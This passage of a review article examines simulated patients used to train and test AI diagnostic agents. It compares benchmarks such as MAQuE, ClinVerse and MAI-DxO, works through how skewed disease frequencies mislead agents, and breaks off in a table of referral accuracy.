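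Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, introduced MAQuE, a benchmark with 2,824 simulated patients from 21 medical specialties. It divides each record into separate facts, which makes it possible to limit how many the patient reveals at once and to measure how many the doctor agent uncovers. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini interviewed and diagnosed the patients as the researchers made them gradually more realistic:

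| Patient behaviour | Correct diagnoses | Information uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic patient | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| Also reveals at most three facts per answer | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| Also uses vague, everyday language | 52.0% | 39.7% |
| Also has lapses of memory or understanding, and emotional reactions | 51.4% | 39.5% |

Limiting the facts per answer greatly reduced how much information the model uncovered but hardly affected its accuracy, perhaps because it still learned the most important facts. Vague language caused most of the drop in accuracy. The last step seems to have done almost no further harm, but the experiment can't show what it would do alone, because those patients were already guarded and vague.

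A larger comparison shows how much diagnostic accuracy is lost in the interview itself. Gong and colleagues had GPT-5 make the diagnosis from information that other models had gathered. GPT-5 was right 85.2% of the time with the full record, but only 69.2% after an interview by GPT-4o, the best interviewer tested.

Vague language did no harm in MedDialBench, which seems to conflict with the result from MAQuE. The most likely reason is that an unclear answer does more harm in MAQuE, where the doctor agent has ten rounds instead of 20 and each answer contains at most three facts. MedDialBench's incoherent patients talked at length and revealed slightly more information than cooperative ones. VeriSim, where rambling caused many failures, limits answers to 50 words, so a digression leaves less room for symptoms. MedDialBench's doctor agents were also much stronger models. Incoherence therefore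 seems to matter mainly when it displaces information, which can depend on the simulator's length limits.

### Compared with human speakers

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated patients with human actors, whereas the experiments described above all compare one kind of simulated patient with another. The actors had played patients with respiratory problems in 21 interviews, and ten language models then answered the same 1,095 questions and remarks from the doctor.

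The actors averaged 12.9 words per answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 words and Mixtral-8x7B, an older model, almost 90. All ten models kept closer to the doctor's question than the actors did, and used fewer fillers and hesitations. An automatic classifier labelled 69% of the actors' answers as emotionally neutral, about 18 percentage points more than the models' answers, and detected more fear, sadness and disgust in the models' answers.

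The classifier is crude, since it detected disgust in 13.5% of the actors' answers, possibly because they were talking about phlegm. But if the finding about fear is correct, adding anxiety to every simulated patient could make some of them less realistic.

The study can't directly measure whether models reveal too many facts, because the researchers wrote the models' instructions from what the actors had said. Anything an actor left out was missing from the instructions too. Actors are also an imperfect stand-in for patients, since they have learned a case and aren't ill or frightened.

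Larger comparisons with ordinary people come from outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less, cooperated more, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. These differences could change how often the AI agent succeeded. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses about 1,000 real chatbot conversations for comparison and also warns that simulated users can make a chatbot look better than it is. Patients may differ from these users, but simulated patients and simulated users both overshare.

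The best-known medical evidence is a randomised trial from Oxford by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public used chatbots for medical scenarios. According to Luo and colleagues, the models were 94.9% accurate when tested alone but only 34.5% accurate when people used them. This fall is much larger than any behaviour caused in MedDialBench. The two percentages don't show how much of the fall came from incomplete descriptions, because people can also misunderstand or ignore a correct answer.

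### Where the noise levels come from

The designers of these simulators cite research to show that each behaviour exists, but they choose its frequency and severity by hand. Mansouri and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of US adults had limited health literacy. VeriSim gives each patient two of six kinds of noise. If it picks them evenly, a third of its patients will have limited medical vocabulary, which is close to the survey's figure. But a third will also ramble, and a third will have a fixed belief about their diagnosis, and no survey supports either figure. The researchers chose two kinds per patient because one seemed too easy and three made the conversations less natural.

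If a designer used all 37 of PatientSim's personas equally often, about half of the patients would have poor recall and fewer than 3% would be highly confused. These proportions would follow from the list of personas, so they would be the same whether the simulated clinic treated students or people with dementia.

These choices determine how to interpret the falls in accuracy. VeriSim compares patients who have no communication problems with patients who all have two, and a real clinic presumably lies somewhere in between. With MedDialBench's results, a designer can estimate the fall for any mixture:

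accuracy in the clinic = Σ (share of patients with a behaviour × accuracy with that behaviour)

If 5% of patients invented symptoms, 20% withheld information and the rest cooperated, average accuracy would fall by about three percentage points, from 78.8% to 75.7%. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which 60% to 81% of patients reported withholding relevant information, and in which patients exaggerated or invented symptoms in 15% to 50% of clinical assessments. At the low end of both ranges (60% withholding and 15% exaggerating or inventing), accuracy would fall by about nine points.

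Even that estimate is doubtful, because the published rates include milder behavior than the scripts simulate. A person who once hid a drinking habit from a doctor counts as withholding in a survey, while one of MedDialBench's withholding patients initially hides nine of 15 important facts. Exaggerating a real pain is also much less misleading than inventing the symptoms of another disease.

How much a patient withholds also depends on the doctor. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a psychiatric simulator in which disclosure depends on the question and how sensitive the subject is. In MedDialBench, the level of each behaviour stays fixed throughout the conversation, so a doctor agent can draw out individual facts but can't make the patient more trusting. Rates of withholding measured with human doctors may not apply to AI doctors, since some people might find it easier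 to admit something embarrassing to a machine and others might trust it less. Recordings of real patients talking to doctor agents would be the most direct way to set the levels.

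## How a skewed case mix changes what a doctor agent learns

A doctor agent can learn from simulated patients what each disease looks like and how common it is. Designers often choose the disease rates for convenience. Agent Hospital's first version, for example, gave eight diseases almost the same number of patients. An agent that applies such rates in a real clinic will misjudge patients, even if every simulated patient was realistic.

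### Prevalence shift in numbers

Suppose a rare disease and a common one cause similar symptoms, but one finding appears in 90% of patients with the rare disease and 10% of patients with the common one. The two diseases are equally frequent in training, while in the clinic one patient has the rare disease for every 99 with the common one. The finding is nine times as common in the rare disease, so Bayes' rule in odds form, as used in the heart attack example, multiplies the odds of the rare disease by 9 when a patient has the finding.

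In training, the odds become 1/1 × 9 = 9, which is a probability of 90%. In the clinic, they become 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, which is a probability of 8.3%.

| Among 1,000 patients | Training | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 500 | 10 |
| Rare disease with the finding | 450 | 9 |
| Common disease with the finding | 50 | 99 |
| Chance of the rare disease, given the finding | 90% | 8.3% |

An agent that diagnosed the rare disease in everyone with the finding would be right 900 times out of 1,000 in both places, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. But in the clinic, 99 of its 108 rare-disease diagnoses would be wrong. A doctor there who ignored the finding and always diagnosed the common disease would be right 990 times out of 1,000.

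A designer who knows the real rates can correct the estimate without retraining the agent:

corrected odds = trained odds × (odds in the clinic / odds in training) = 9 × 1/99 = 1/11

With more than two diseases, the designer multiplies each disease's estimated probability by its rate in the clinic, divides by its rate in training, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

The correction is harder in practice because a doctor agent often names a diagnosis without giving a probability. The formula also holds only if the agent learned its rates entirely from the simulation. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about which diseases are common, so its estimate may lie between 8.3% and 90%, and the full correction could overshoot.

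The correction also fails under presentation shift. Suppose the simulated patients are too typical, and only 45% of real patients with the rare disease have the finding. A patient with the finding then has a 4.3% chance of having the disease, but the corrected estimate is still 8.3%. For a patient without the finding, the true chance is 0.6%, more than five times the corrected estimate of 0.11%. As with heart attacks without chest pain, the simulation misrepresents how the disease presents, and adjusting the disease's frequency can't fix that.

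No published experiment seems to have trained doctor agents on different disease frequencies in the same simulated hospital and compared their habits. The effects below are therefore mostly inferred from how the agents learn, and measurements are included where they exist.

### Retrieval from stored cases

Some agents look up past patients who resemble the new one, as Agent Hospital's agents do with their store of solved cases. An agent that follows the majority of the cases it retrieves will exaggerate any skew in the store. In the example above, 90% of the stored patients with the finding would have the rare disease. If the agent retrieved three of them at random and followed the majority, it would diagnose the rare disease 97% of the time. If the store matched the clinic's proportions, it would do so 2% of the time.

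The agent would probably over-diagnose any disease that is too common in its store of solved cases, and order the tests that go with it. It would also tend to miss atypical patients, because the store leaves out the cases the agent got wrong.

The best measurement of how strongly stored examples affect an agent comes from Doctor-R1, the small doctor agent that Lai and colleagues built at Tsinghua. It stores high-scoring moments from earlier consultations, each recording the patient's situation and what the doctor did next, and retrieves two as a guide. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, the agent scored 36.3 with relevant examples, 31.7 with none and 22.0 with random ones, so unsuitable examples were much worse than none. Unlike random examples, those from a skewed store would look relevant, which could make them harder to disregard.

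One of the paper's case studies shows how a retrieved example can redirect a consultation. A 55-year-old woman with heart failure and diabetes had sudden pain behind the breastbone that worsened when she swallowed. Doctor-R1 retrieved the case of an earlier patient with neck pain on swallowing, asked about trouble swallowing, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed gullet. Lai and colleagues suggest that without the example an agent might have considered only heart disease. But a heart attack is a serious possibility in such a patient, and a store with too many throat and gullet disorders could steer the agent away from that diagnosis. This danger remains hypothetical, since physicians who reviewed a small sample of retrieved examples judged 84% helpful and none harmful.

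### Rules written after errors

The mix of patients an agent sees affects which mistakes it makes, and so what it learns from them. Suppose it diagnoses the rare disease whenever it sees the finding. Per 1,000 training patients, it would make 50 false alarms and miss 50 cases, so it would learn as many rules for avoiding false alarms as for avoiding missed cases. Per 1,000 patients in the clinic, it would make 99 false alarms and miss one case, so nearly all its rules would be for avoiding false alarms. An agent that used its training rules in the clinic would probably over-test for the rare disease and over-diagnose it.

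The rules also don't record how common each disease was in training. "If the finding is present, diagnose the rare disease" is right 90% of the time in training but 8.3% of the time in the clinic. The agent also writes no rules about diseases missing from the simulation, because it has no cases of them to misdiagnose.

*MedEvoEval*, the simulation in which Zhang tested this kind of learning, stores rules written as "if … then" or "if … avoid". One sample rule recommends an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage if chest discomfort gets worse with exertion. This is good advice, but it would not prompt an agent to test a patient whose heart attack is painless. After three rounds of practice, the memory held 1,188 records of failures and 312 of successes, along with 3,000 rules.

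Zhang also measured the rules' effect by giving the agent, in 100 cases, either rules relevant to the patient or the same number of rules meant for other patients. With relevant rules, it ordered 1.50 tests per patient instead of 1.22, the only significant difference among nine measures. Accuracy was 30% rather than 25%, which could be chance. The extra tests may have been useful, so this isn't proof of over-testing. In a separate comparison on 200 new cases, the agent ordered about as many tests with its full memory as without one. Its diagnoses were not significantly better with the memory, even though it kept adding notes during the test that could help with later patients.

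Zhang found no clear forgetting. After the agent had worked through ten groups of 50 cases, its average score on the first nine groups was 0.009 lower than before, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to +0.017. This is only limited reassurance, because the memory never deletes anything and the model's weights don't change, so new notes could do harm only by crowding out older ones when the agent searches its memory.

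In another run, Zhang changed the symptom combinations, necessary tests or wording in two of the ten groups. The agent's average score rose from 0.230 to 0.348 on these cases, but an agent without memory improved almost as much, from 0.238 to 0.345, so the changed cases were probably just easier. This run is the closest *MedEvoEval* comes to testing a new case mix, but it didn't change how common each disease was.

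### Changes to the model's weights

Doctor-R1 also learns by changing its weights. Lai and colleagues used three copies of the open model Qwen3-8B as doctor, patient and judge, and trained the doctor on 100,000 simulated dialogues derived from real ones. The judge scores each turn on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning and empathy. The final diagnosis earns 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. The doctor model generates several responses to the same situation, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

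The case mix affects which diagnosis earns more. Ignoring partial credit, the average rewards for a patient with the finding would be:

| Diagnosis | Training, 50% rare disease | Clinic, 1% rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Common disease | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Under the same reward, training on equal numbers of patients with each disease would push the model towards diagnosing the rare one, whereas training on the clinic's proportions would push it towards the common one. The two diagnoses have the same average reward when 10% of patients have the rare disease, so a designer could raise its share from 1% to 9% without changing which diagnosis has the higher average reward.

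The eight qualities don't include the cost of tests, so an agent that recommended needless tests might lose few points. It might also handle mild illness badly, because Lai and colleagues kept only source dialogues with more than five turns. If simple problems take fewer turns, this removed some of the patients that clinics see most often.

These effects are inferences, because Lai and colleagues break down their results by type of task and skill, not by disease. Their results do show that training changes the agent's behaviour in line with the reward. Diagnostic accuracy on MAQuE, the benchmark of guarded and vague patients, rose from 49% to 60%. When they stopped rewarding empathy and humility, the agent's score on HealthBench's communication tasks fell from 47.2 to 39.4. Diagnostic habits probably respond to rewards in the same way.

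Habits in a model's weights are also harder to remove. A designer can read and delete a bad rule, or rebalance a store of cases, but would have to retrain Doctor-R1 or correct its answers afterwards.

### Models trained on their own clinical text

A skew can grow if a model's output becomes the training data for the next model. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme version of this. They trained a model on real clinical data and had it generate synthetic data. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic data alone, and repeated the process until they reached a fourth generation. The three best-known results come from separate experiments:

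| What the models produced | Change by the fourth generation |
|---|---|
| Radiology reports, without images | Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample |
| Chest X-ray images | Men rose from 53% to 70% of patients, and ages clustered around 60 |
| Reports on real chest X-rays | False reassurance rose from 13.3% to 40.3% |

False reassurance means reporting nothing acute when the X-ray shows serious disease. The X-rays were real in every generation, and only the reports the model learned from were synthetic.

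The general trend is convincing, but some details conflict. In one analysis, the last model classified 95% of the X-rays as showing a collapsed lung, but in another it classified 95% of them as normal.

The main design is much harsher than ordinary practice because only the first generation trained on real text, and nobody checked the synthetic text before the next generation trained on it. The radiology reports came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The larger Qwen3-8B, trained on notes about glaucoma patients, failed differently. Its vocabulary more than tripled, mostly through irrelevant words, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

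Simulated hospitals usually generate patients with an existing model and don't retrain it on the results, so the first generation in a retraining experiment is the closest comparison. In one collection of clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 in the real text to 464 in the first synthetic generation, a loss of 29%, and to 222 in the fourth. The model had only about 630 notes to learn from, and a current model would probably lose fewer terms. Doctor-R1 reuses its own best-scoring turns, but its diagnoses earn points only if they match the patient's record, which should limit any drift.

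He and colleagues also tried mixing in real reports, but no mixture fully prevented the loss. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts real reports. With no real text, it rose from about 5.4 to 211.5 by the fourth generation, but only to 8.2 with 25% real text, 6.8 with 50% and 6.2 with 75%. Vocabulary still collapsed, to 43 words with 25% real text, compared with 62 with none. These tests tracked words and medical terms in general, so they don't show whether fractures and masses returned.

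Using half real and half synthetic X-ray images brought the share of men back to 52.6%. The ages remained distorted even with 75% real images, though less than before. Generating up to five times as much synthetic text worsened perplexity to 347.

Filtering helped somewhat. When 25% of the text was real, it raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93. The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, but among the real reports it favoured unusual ones to preserve rare findings. The quality checks in Agent Hospital and *Patient-Zero* do not protect unusual patients in this way.

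### What happens when the training mix changes

The closest experiment with a language model concerns RaDaR, an open model for diagnosing rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. When they varied the synthetic data, the results suggested that synthetic cases help with diseases that have few real examples, and that adding more helps further, at least within the range tested. RaDaR's lead over other models was largest for the rarest diseases. In a test of early diagnosis from vague signs, it beat the next-best model by 6.9 percentage points on diseases that affect about one person in a million, and by 1.1 points on those that affect one to five people in 10,000.

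This gives some support to adding rare-disease cases, although the lead over other models may have other causes, and adding synthetic cases also changes the number and style of cases. A larger weakness is that every patient in the benchmark has a rare disease, so a model that suspected rare diseases in everyone would not be penalised. In a randomised trial, RaDaR also raised doctors' accuracy by 21 percentage points over internet search alone, but Chen and colleagues again measured accuracy on rare diseases, not false alarms in patients with common ones.

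Research on human trainees has varied the mix more directly. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, 103 medical students practised on sets in which either 30% or 70% of the X-rays were normal, then took a test in which 60% were normal. The researchers expected a trade-off between detecting disease and recognising normal images. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* seems to show such a trade-off. After radiologists worked through a training set focused on particular abnormalities, their sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 11.4% higher on a second set, but their specificity (the share of normal cases they recognised) was 18.5% lower. The two sets contained different images, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these changes.

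The same experiment would be easier with doctor agents. A designer could train identical copies of an agent on different case mixes and test them on the same patients, whereas two groups of students always differ a little from the start.

### The case for oversampling rare diseases

Training need not copy the clinic's proportions. Language models are often weakest on rare diseases, so practice on those could help most. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a baseline doctor agent diagnosed 56.3% of common diseases correctly but only 37.1% of rare ones. Dividing the consultation among several agents raised these figures to 61.1% and 49.0%, so extra training isn't the only way to improve diagnosis.

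Language models often have trouble ranking rare diseases. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested them on 145 real hospital patients with rare diseases. Most of the patients they failed on had at least one finding that matched the disease, but the models ranked other conditions above it. One matching finding is weak evidence, and common diseases usually should rank higher. Still, a disease with an 8% chance belongs on the doctor's list, and practice could teach an agent to keep it there.

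Rarity alone is a poor guide to which diseases need more practice. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that models do better on less rare diseases partly because a few of these are famous and appear often in training text. The models were right in about 40% of the less rare cases, but their average accuracy was about 10% when every disease counted equally. A designer would do better to measure which diseases the agent gets wrong and add patients who have them.

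Radiologists already accept this kind of imbalance in training. Fewer than one in 100 people screened for breast cancer have it, so a trainee could read 100 real cases without seeing a cancer. Training sets therefore contain many more cancers. *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* also reports one radiologist's complaint that trainees don't usually learn to read normal cases.

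Simulation has another advantage for rare diseases, because the designer knows each patient's intended diagnosis from the start. Real records need labels, and when a disease is rare, even a low error rate can add many false cases relative to the true ones. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers a disease that affects 10% of patients. If a language model labels all of these patients correctly but wrongly labels 10% of the others as having the disease, each 1,000 records will contain 100 true cases and 90 false ones. A perfect diagnostic model would then appear to detect only about 53% of cases. Simulated records avoid this problem only if each patient fits the recorded diagnosis, and Agent Hospital's "common cold" patient, who had COVID-19, did not.

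Oversampling is therefore reasonable if the designer can undo its effect on the agent's estimates. That requires a record of how common each disease was in training, an estimate of how common it is in the clinic, and realistic symptoms for both the rare disease and the common ones that resemble it. The designer should draw the extra patients at random from everyone with the disease, including those without the telltale finding. Choosing only the clearest cases would also change which symptoms the agent associates with the disease, and correcting the rates would not fix that.

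A more cautious designer could keep the rare disease below the share of cases at which it becomes the better guess (10% in the example), or finish training on a case mix that matches the clinic's. Either way, the designer needs to test the agent on many patients with common diseases, because false alarms in these patients are the main harm from oversampling.

Some extra suspicion of the rare disease is worth keeping. If an agent in the clinic ordered a further test for all 108 patients with the finding, those tested would include nine of the ten people with the rare disease, or one in every 12 patients tested. That could be good medicine if the disease is dangerous and the test is cheap and safe. Treating all 108 for the rare disease without testing them would be much harder to justify.

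## What better scores on simulated patients show

Overall accuracy weights each disease by its share of the test patients:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of patients with the disease × accuracy on that disease)

The same training can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on which patients are in the test. For example, suppose training lowers an agent's accuracy on common diseases from 90% to 88% and raises it on rare ones from 40% to 90%. Its score would fall slightly on a test with only common diseases and rise sharply on a test with many rare ones.

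| Common to rare patients | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 65.0% | 89.0% | +24.0 |
| 95 to 5 | 87.5% | 88.1% | +0.6 |
| 98 to 2 | 89.0% | 88.0% | −1.0 |

The agent has learned the same things in each case. The gains and losses from its training cancel out when about one patient in 26 has a rare disease.

The training may be worthwhile even if overall accuracy falls by one point. Among 1,000 patients, 980 with common diseases and 20 with rare ones, the agent would correctly diagnose ten more of the rare diseases and about 20 fewer of the common ones. If the rare diseases are treatable cancers and the new errors are colds misdiagnosed as flu, most doctors would accept that trade. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so readers also need to know which errors the agent makes.

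### What a paper has to report

Readers who want to recalculate a score for their own clinic need to know how many test patients had each disease and how many of them the agent diagnosed correctly before and after training. They also need the wrong diagnoses it gave and its results for people with nothing seriously wrong, which reveal false alarms. If accuracy depends strongly on age or severity, the paper should break the results down by these too.

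A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of patients behind it. An agent that correctly diagnoses nine of ten patients with rare diseases scores 90%, but its true accuracy could be from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%. An even split between common and rare diseases is therefore a good test design, provided the paper reports results for each group so that readers can weight them by the proportions in their own clinic.

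*ClinVerse*, which turns hospital admissions into simulated consultations, reports some results by disease. An untrained agent based on the open model Qwen3-32B put 71% of heart failure patients in the right group of diseases, but only 2.5% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a ward with only these two kinds of patients, it would be right 54% of the time if three quarters had heart failure, and 20% of the time if three quarters had sepsis. The paper doesn't report results by disease for the trained agents, so readers can't tell which patients benefited from the training.

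Recalculating a score in this way corrects for prevalence shift. It can't correct for presentation shift, which changes the accuracy on each disease itself.

### Five kinds of test

Testing whether accuracy carries over requires patients from a different source. The table lists five sources, starting with the one closest to the training patients.

| Test patients | What a gain rules out | What could still explain the gain |
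|---|---|---|
| New patients from the same generator | The agent only remembers individual patients | It has learned how this generator describes diseases |
| Patients from another generator | The gain depends on one generator's wording | Both generators make patients too typical |
| Exam questions | The gain depends on patients invented by a language model | Better exam technique, or knowledge from other study material |
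| Cases built from real records | The gain depends on invented combinations of illness and test results | Hindsight in the records, selected cases or an unrealistic patient agent |
| Real consultations | The gain depends on a simulated patient | Unusual patients, or doctors who adopt the agent's suggestions |

The order is only approximate. People write exam questions, but a conversation with a patient from another generator is more like a consultation. A project can also skip a step, as Agent Hospital did when it went from its own patients straight to MedQA. A good result with any of these sources still depends on the case mix. Synthetic Hospital's patients, for example, have the diseases that exam writers like to ask about.

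*ClinVerse* includes a rare test of whether training an agent in one simulator improves its performance in another. Six training methods used in the paper's own simulator all improved the agent's diagnoses in AI Hospital, which has 506 cases from the web. The agent scored 23.3 on a combined measure of precision and recall before training, and the gains ranged from 0.3 to 8.4 points. But a language model that rated the quality of the consultations gave lower marks after training with four of the six methods, and the marks fell most for the two methods that improved diagnosis most.

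Transfer in the other direction mostly failed. Three agents practised on 406 AI Hospital cases and were then tested in the new simulator. One chose the right disease group 0.4 points more often than an untrained agent, and the other two did so 1.6 and 7.0 points less often. *ClinVerse* presents this contrast as support for its own simulator. That may be right, but the agents trained in that simulator had also practised much more, on 1,000 or 5,000 consultations. The result does at least show that practice on one set of simulated patients can make an agent worse with another.

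### MAI-DxO: one system, two case mixes

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO shows how much an AI's lead over doctors can depend on the cases. The system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches costs and the fifth checks the panel's work.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a diagnostic test for human and AI doctors from 304 consecutive cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them for their difficulty and teaching value. Each case opened with two or three sentences about the patient. A "gatekeeper" model held the full article and revealed a finding only when the doctor asked for it. If the article didn't mention a test, the gatekeeper made up a result that fitted the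 case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and its most accurate version diagnosed 85.5%. Twenty-one physicians averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. They also worked without search engines, language models or other online sources, because the answers were on the internet.

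A larger study in *Science* in October 2026 relaxed this last condition. According to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO*, physicians got 22% of the journal's cases right without outside resources and 36% with them. Access to references alone therefore cut the ratio of the AI's score to the physicians' from almost four to a little over two.

The *Science* study also added 325 emergency cases from the Boston hospital where the MIMIC records come from. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results for physicians with references:

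| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

The lead is still large on the more typical cases, but it is almost 14 points smaller, mainly because the physicians did better. It would probably shrink further with an ordinary family doctor's patients. If physicians were right about 90% of those patients, no system could lead them by more than 10 points.

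The emergency cases also don't represent everyone who comes to an emergency department. They come from the database described in *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), which covers about 425,000 emergency stays. Microsoft's set has 488 of these stays, all from patients whom the hospital then admitted, so it leaves out patients whom doctors examined and sent home. The study used 163 cases for development and 325 for the evaluation. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the selection required a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded people who went straight to intensive care.

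Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the other cases have a similar error rate, even a perfect doctor would lose many points. But the reviewers may have started with the most doubtful cases, in which case the error rate for the rest would be lower.

The most serious gap, which Nori and colleagues acknowledge, is that their set contained no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false alarms. In a clinic where ten of 1,000 patients have a serious disease, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about ten false alarms among the other 990, and a rate of 20% would mean about 198. MAI-DxO's score on the journal's cases would be the same either way. Adding patients whom the hospital admitted doesn't solve this, because nearly all of them are ill.

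Memorisation is a smaller concern for the 2025 results. The team kept back the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the others. Newer models, such as the GPT-5.5 version that Microsoft tested in 2026, may have been trained on more of the published cases.

### ClinVerse: patients from hospital admissions

MAI-DxO was not trained on simulated patients, so its scores can't show whether practice on them helps. *ClinVerse* tests this with about 150,000 cases from MIMIC-IV and an intensive care database from Salzburg. It covers only people ill enough to be admitted to hospital, and leaves out admissions whose records contained too little evidence. The patient agent has the symptoms and history, while a separate part of the program holds the test results and the diagnosis.

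Hospital records contain little about patients' lives, so the designers add a profile from Synthea with earlier illnesses, long-term medicines, allergies and social history. The program matches the profile to the patient's age, sex and secondary diagnoses, but leaves out the main diagnosis so that the profile can't reveal it. This probably weakens some real connections between patients' histories and their main diagnoses. For example, smoking is more common among people with heart attacks than among others of the same age, but a profile generated without the heart attack diagnosis can reflect this only through the patient's other diagnoses. Errors in Synthea's disease patterns can also carry over into the profiles.

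The table shows results for 100 test cases, averaged over five runs. A diagnosis earns credit at two levels, for the right group of related diseases and for the right disease category within it.

| Doctor agent | Right group | Right category | Recorded test results obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 26.0% | 12.4% | 40.8% |
| With MedAgent-Zero | 29.3% | 13.0% | 25.0% |
| With Dynamic Cheatsheet, the best method | 33.4% | 20.6% | 49.3% |
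| GPT-5.6-Luna, untrained | 40.4% | 32.9% | 56.6% |

MedAgent-Zero, the method from Agent Hospital, raised accuracy there from 77% to 95%. With patients from real records, it gained three points on the group and almost nothing on the category, both within the variation between runs. It also obtained far fewer test results. The comparison isn't exact, because Agent Hospital used another model, more practice patients and a list of possible diagnoses. But it is the best available evidence that most of the gain inside Agent Hospital doesn't carry over to patients from another source. Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the agent keeps revising one set of notes, did much better, so practice on simulated patients can help.

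Reinforcement learning improved diagnosis in a different way. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to question patients less and rely more on tests. Its accuracy on the category more than doubled, from 7.8% to 16.6%, while the share of available information it drew from patients fell from 14.3% to 6.7%. The scoring rules may have encouraged this, because they reward an agent for obtaining recorded test results and don't penalize ordering tests. In a clinic, the habit could be expensive, and dangerous when the crucial clue is that the patient has just started a medicine.

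These scores are low partly because of the reference answers. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, saw each complete record and still matched the hospital's category only 46% of the time. In one of the sepsis cases, Qwen3-32B diagnosed an infected bile duct blocked by a gallstone. Such an infection can cause sepsis, so the agent may have found the source and lost the point for not naming the sepsis. *ClinVerse* cautions that this case may not have included enough evidence to infer the recorded diagnosis. A hospital's main diagnosis code also follows billing conventions, so an agent could improve its score by learning how hospitals code.

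The designers tested whether the patient agent reveals information the patient shouldn't know. They asked 600 questions meant to extract a diagnosis, a test result or a whole record. With a single patient agent that had access to the full case, 47% of the answers seemed to reveal such information. Splitting the record and having the program check each answer reduced this to 6%. These figures are approximate because an automatic word search identified the leaks.

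### Tests that nobody ordered

A real record contains only the tests that doctors ordered. *ClinVerse* uses a small model, ClinLab, to predict the results of other tests. *ClinVerse* trained it by hiding a recorded laboratory result and having it predict the value from the rest of the record. Its typical error was 3.7%, and it correctly identified 77% of abnormal results. The doctor agent would therefore have received a misleading value for almost a quarter of the abnormal results.

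ClinLab's accuracy on tests that nobody ordered is unknown, since there is no true result to compare with its predictions. Doctors order tests for a reason, so patients who had a test probably differ from those who didn't. ClinLab's predictions also use the diagnosis and the later course of the illness. Its results could therefore be too typical of the disease, which would be another effect of hindsight on the simulation.

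There is slight evidence that the predictions make cases easier. When the designers replaced a fifth of the recorded values with predictions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the category rose from 12.4% to 14.6%, though this could easily be chance. They interpret the result as evidence that the predictions do no harm, but predictions that make a case easier would produce the same result.

Reporting a missing test as unavailable creates a different problem, because the agent can infer that the original doctors saw no need for the test. In another comparison, agents chose the right group 39.2% of the time with this reply and 35.6% with ClinLab's predictions. As the designers suggest, the agents may have used the missing tests as clues. However, the evidence for this is weak, because accuracy on the category was nearly the same (31.9% and 31.7%).

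### GPAgentBench-2K: visits to a family doctor

Most medicine happens outside hospital admissions. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,428 visits to general practitioners (GPs) in a primary care network, including visits for everyday problems such as tension headaches. The agent can question and examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Unlike MAI-DxO's cases, this benchmark can therefore measure whether an agent recognises when a patient doesn't need a specialist.

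The patients are real but far from a random sample. Of the cases the GP had managed, two senior physicians kept only those where the evidence could confirm the diagnosis, the disease was common enough in primary care, and the diagnosis and treatment were right. For referrals, they checked that the patient needed to be referred and that the GP had chosen the right specialty. These checks make the reference answers more reliable than hospital codes, but they also remove patients whose symptoms remain unexplained, who are a large part of a GP's work.

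GPs managed 284 of the patients in the test set and referred the other 201 (41%). Few practices refer that large a share. The table shows how often six of the 16 models made the right choice between managing and referring. The first column comes from the published scores, and the second is recalculated for a hypothetical practice that refers 10% of its patients.

| Doctor agent | 41% need referral | 10% need referral |
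|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2% | 80% |
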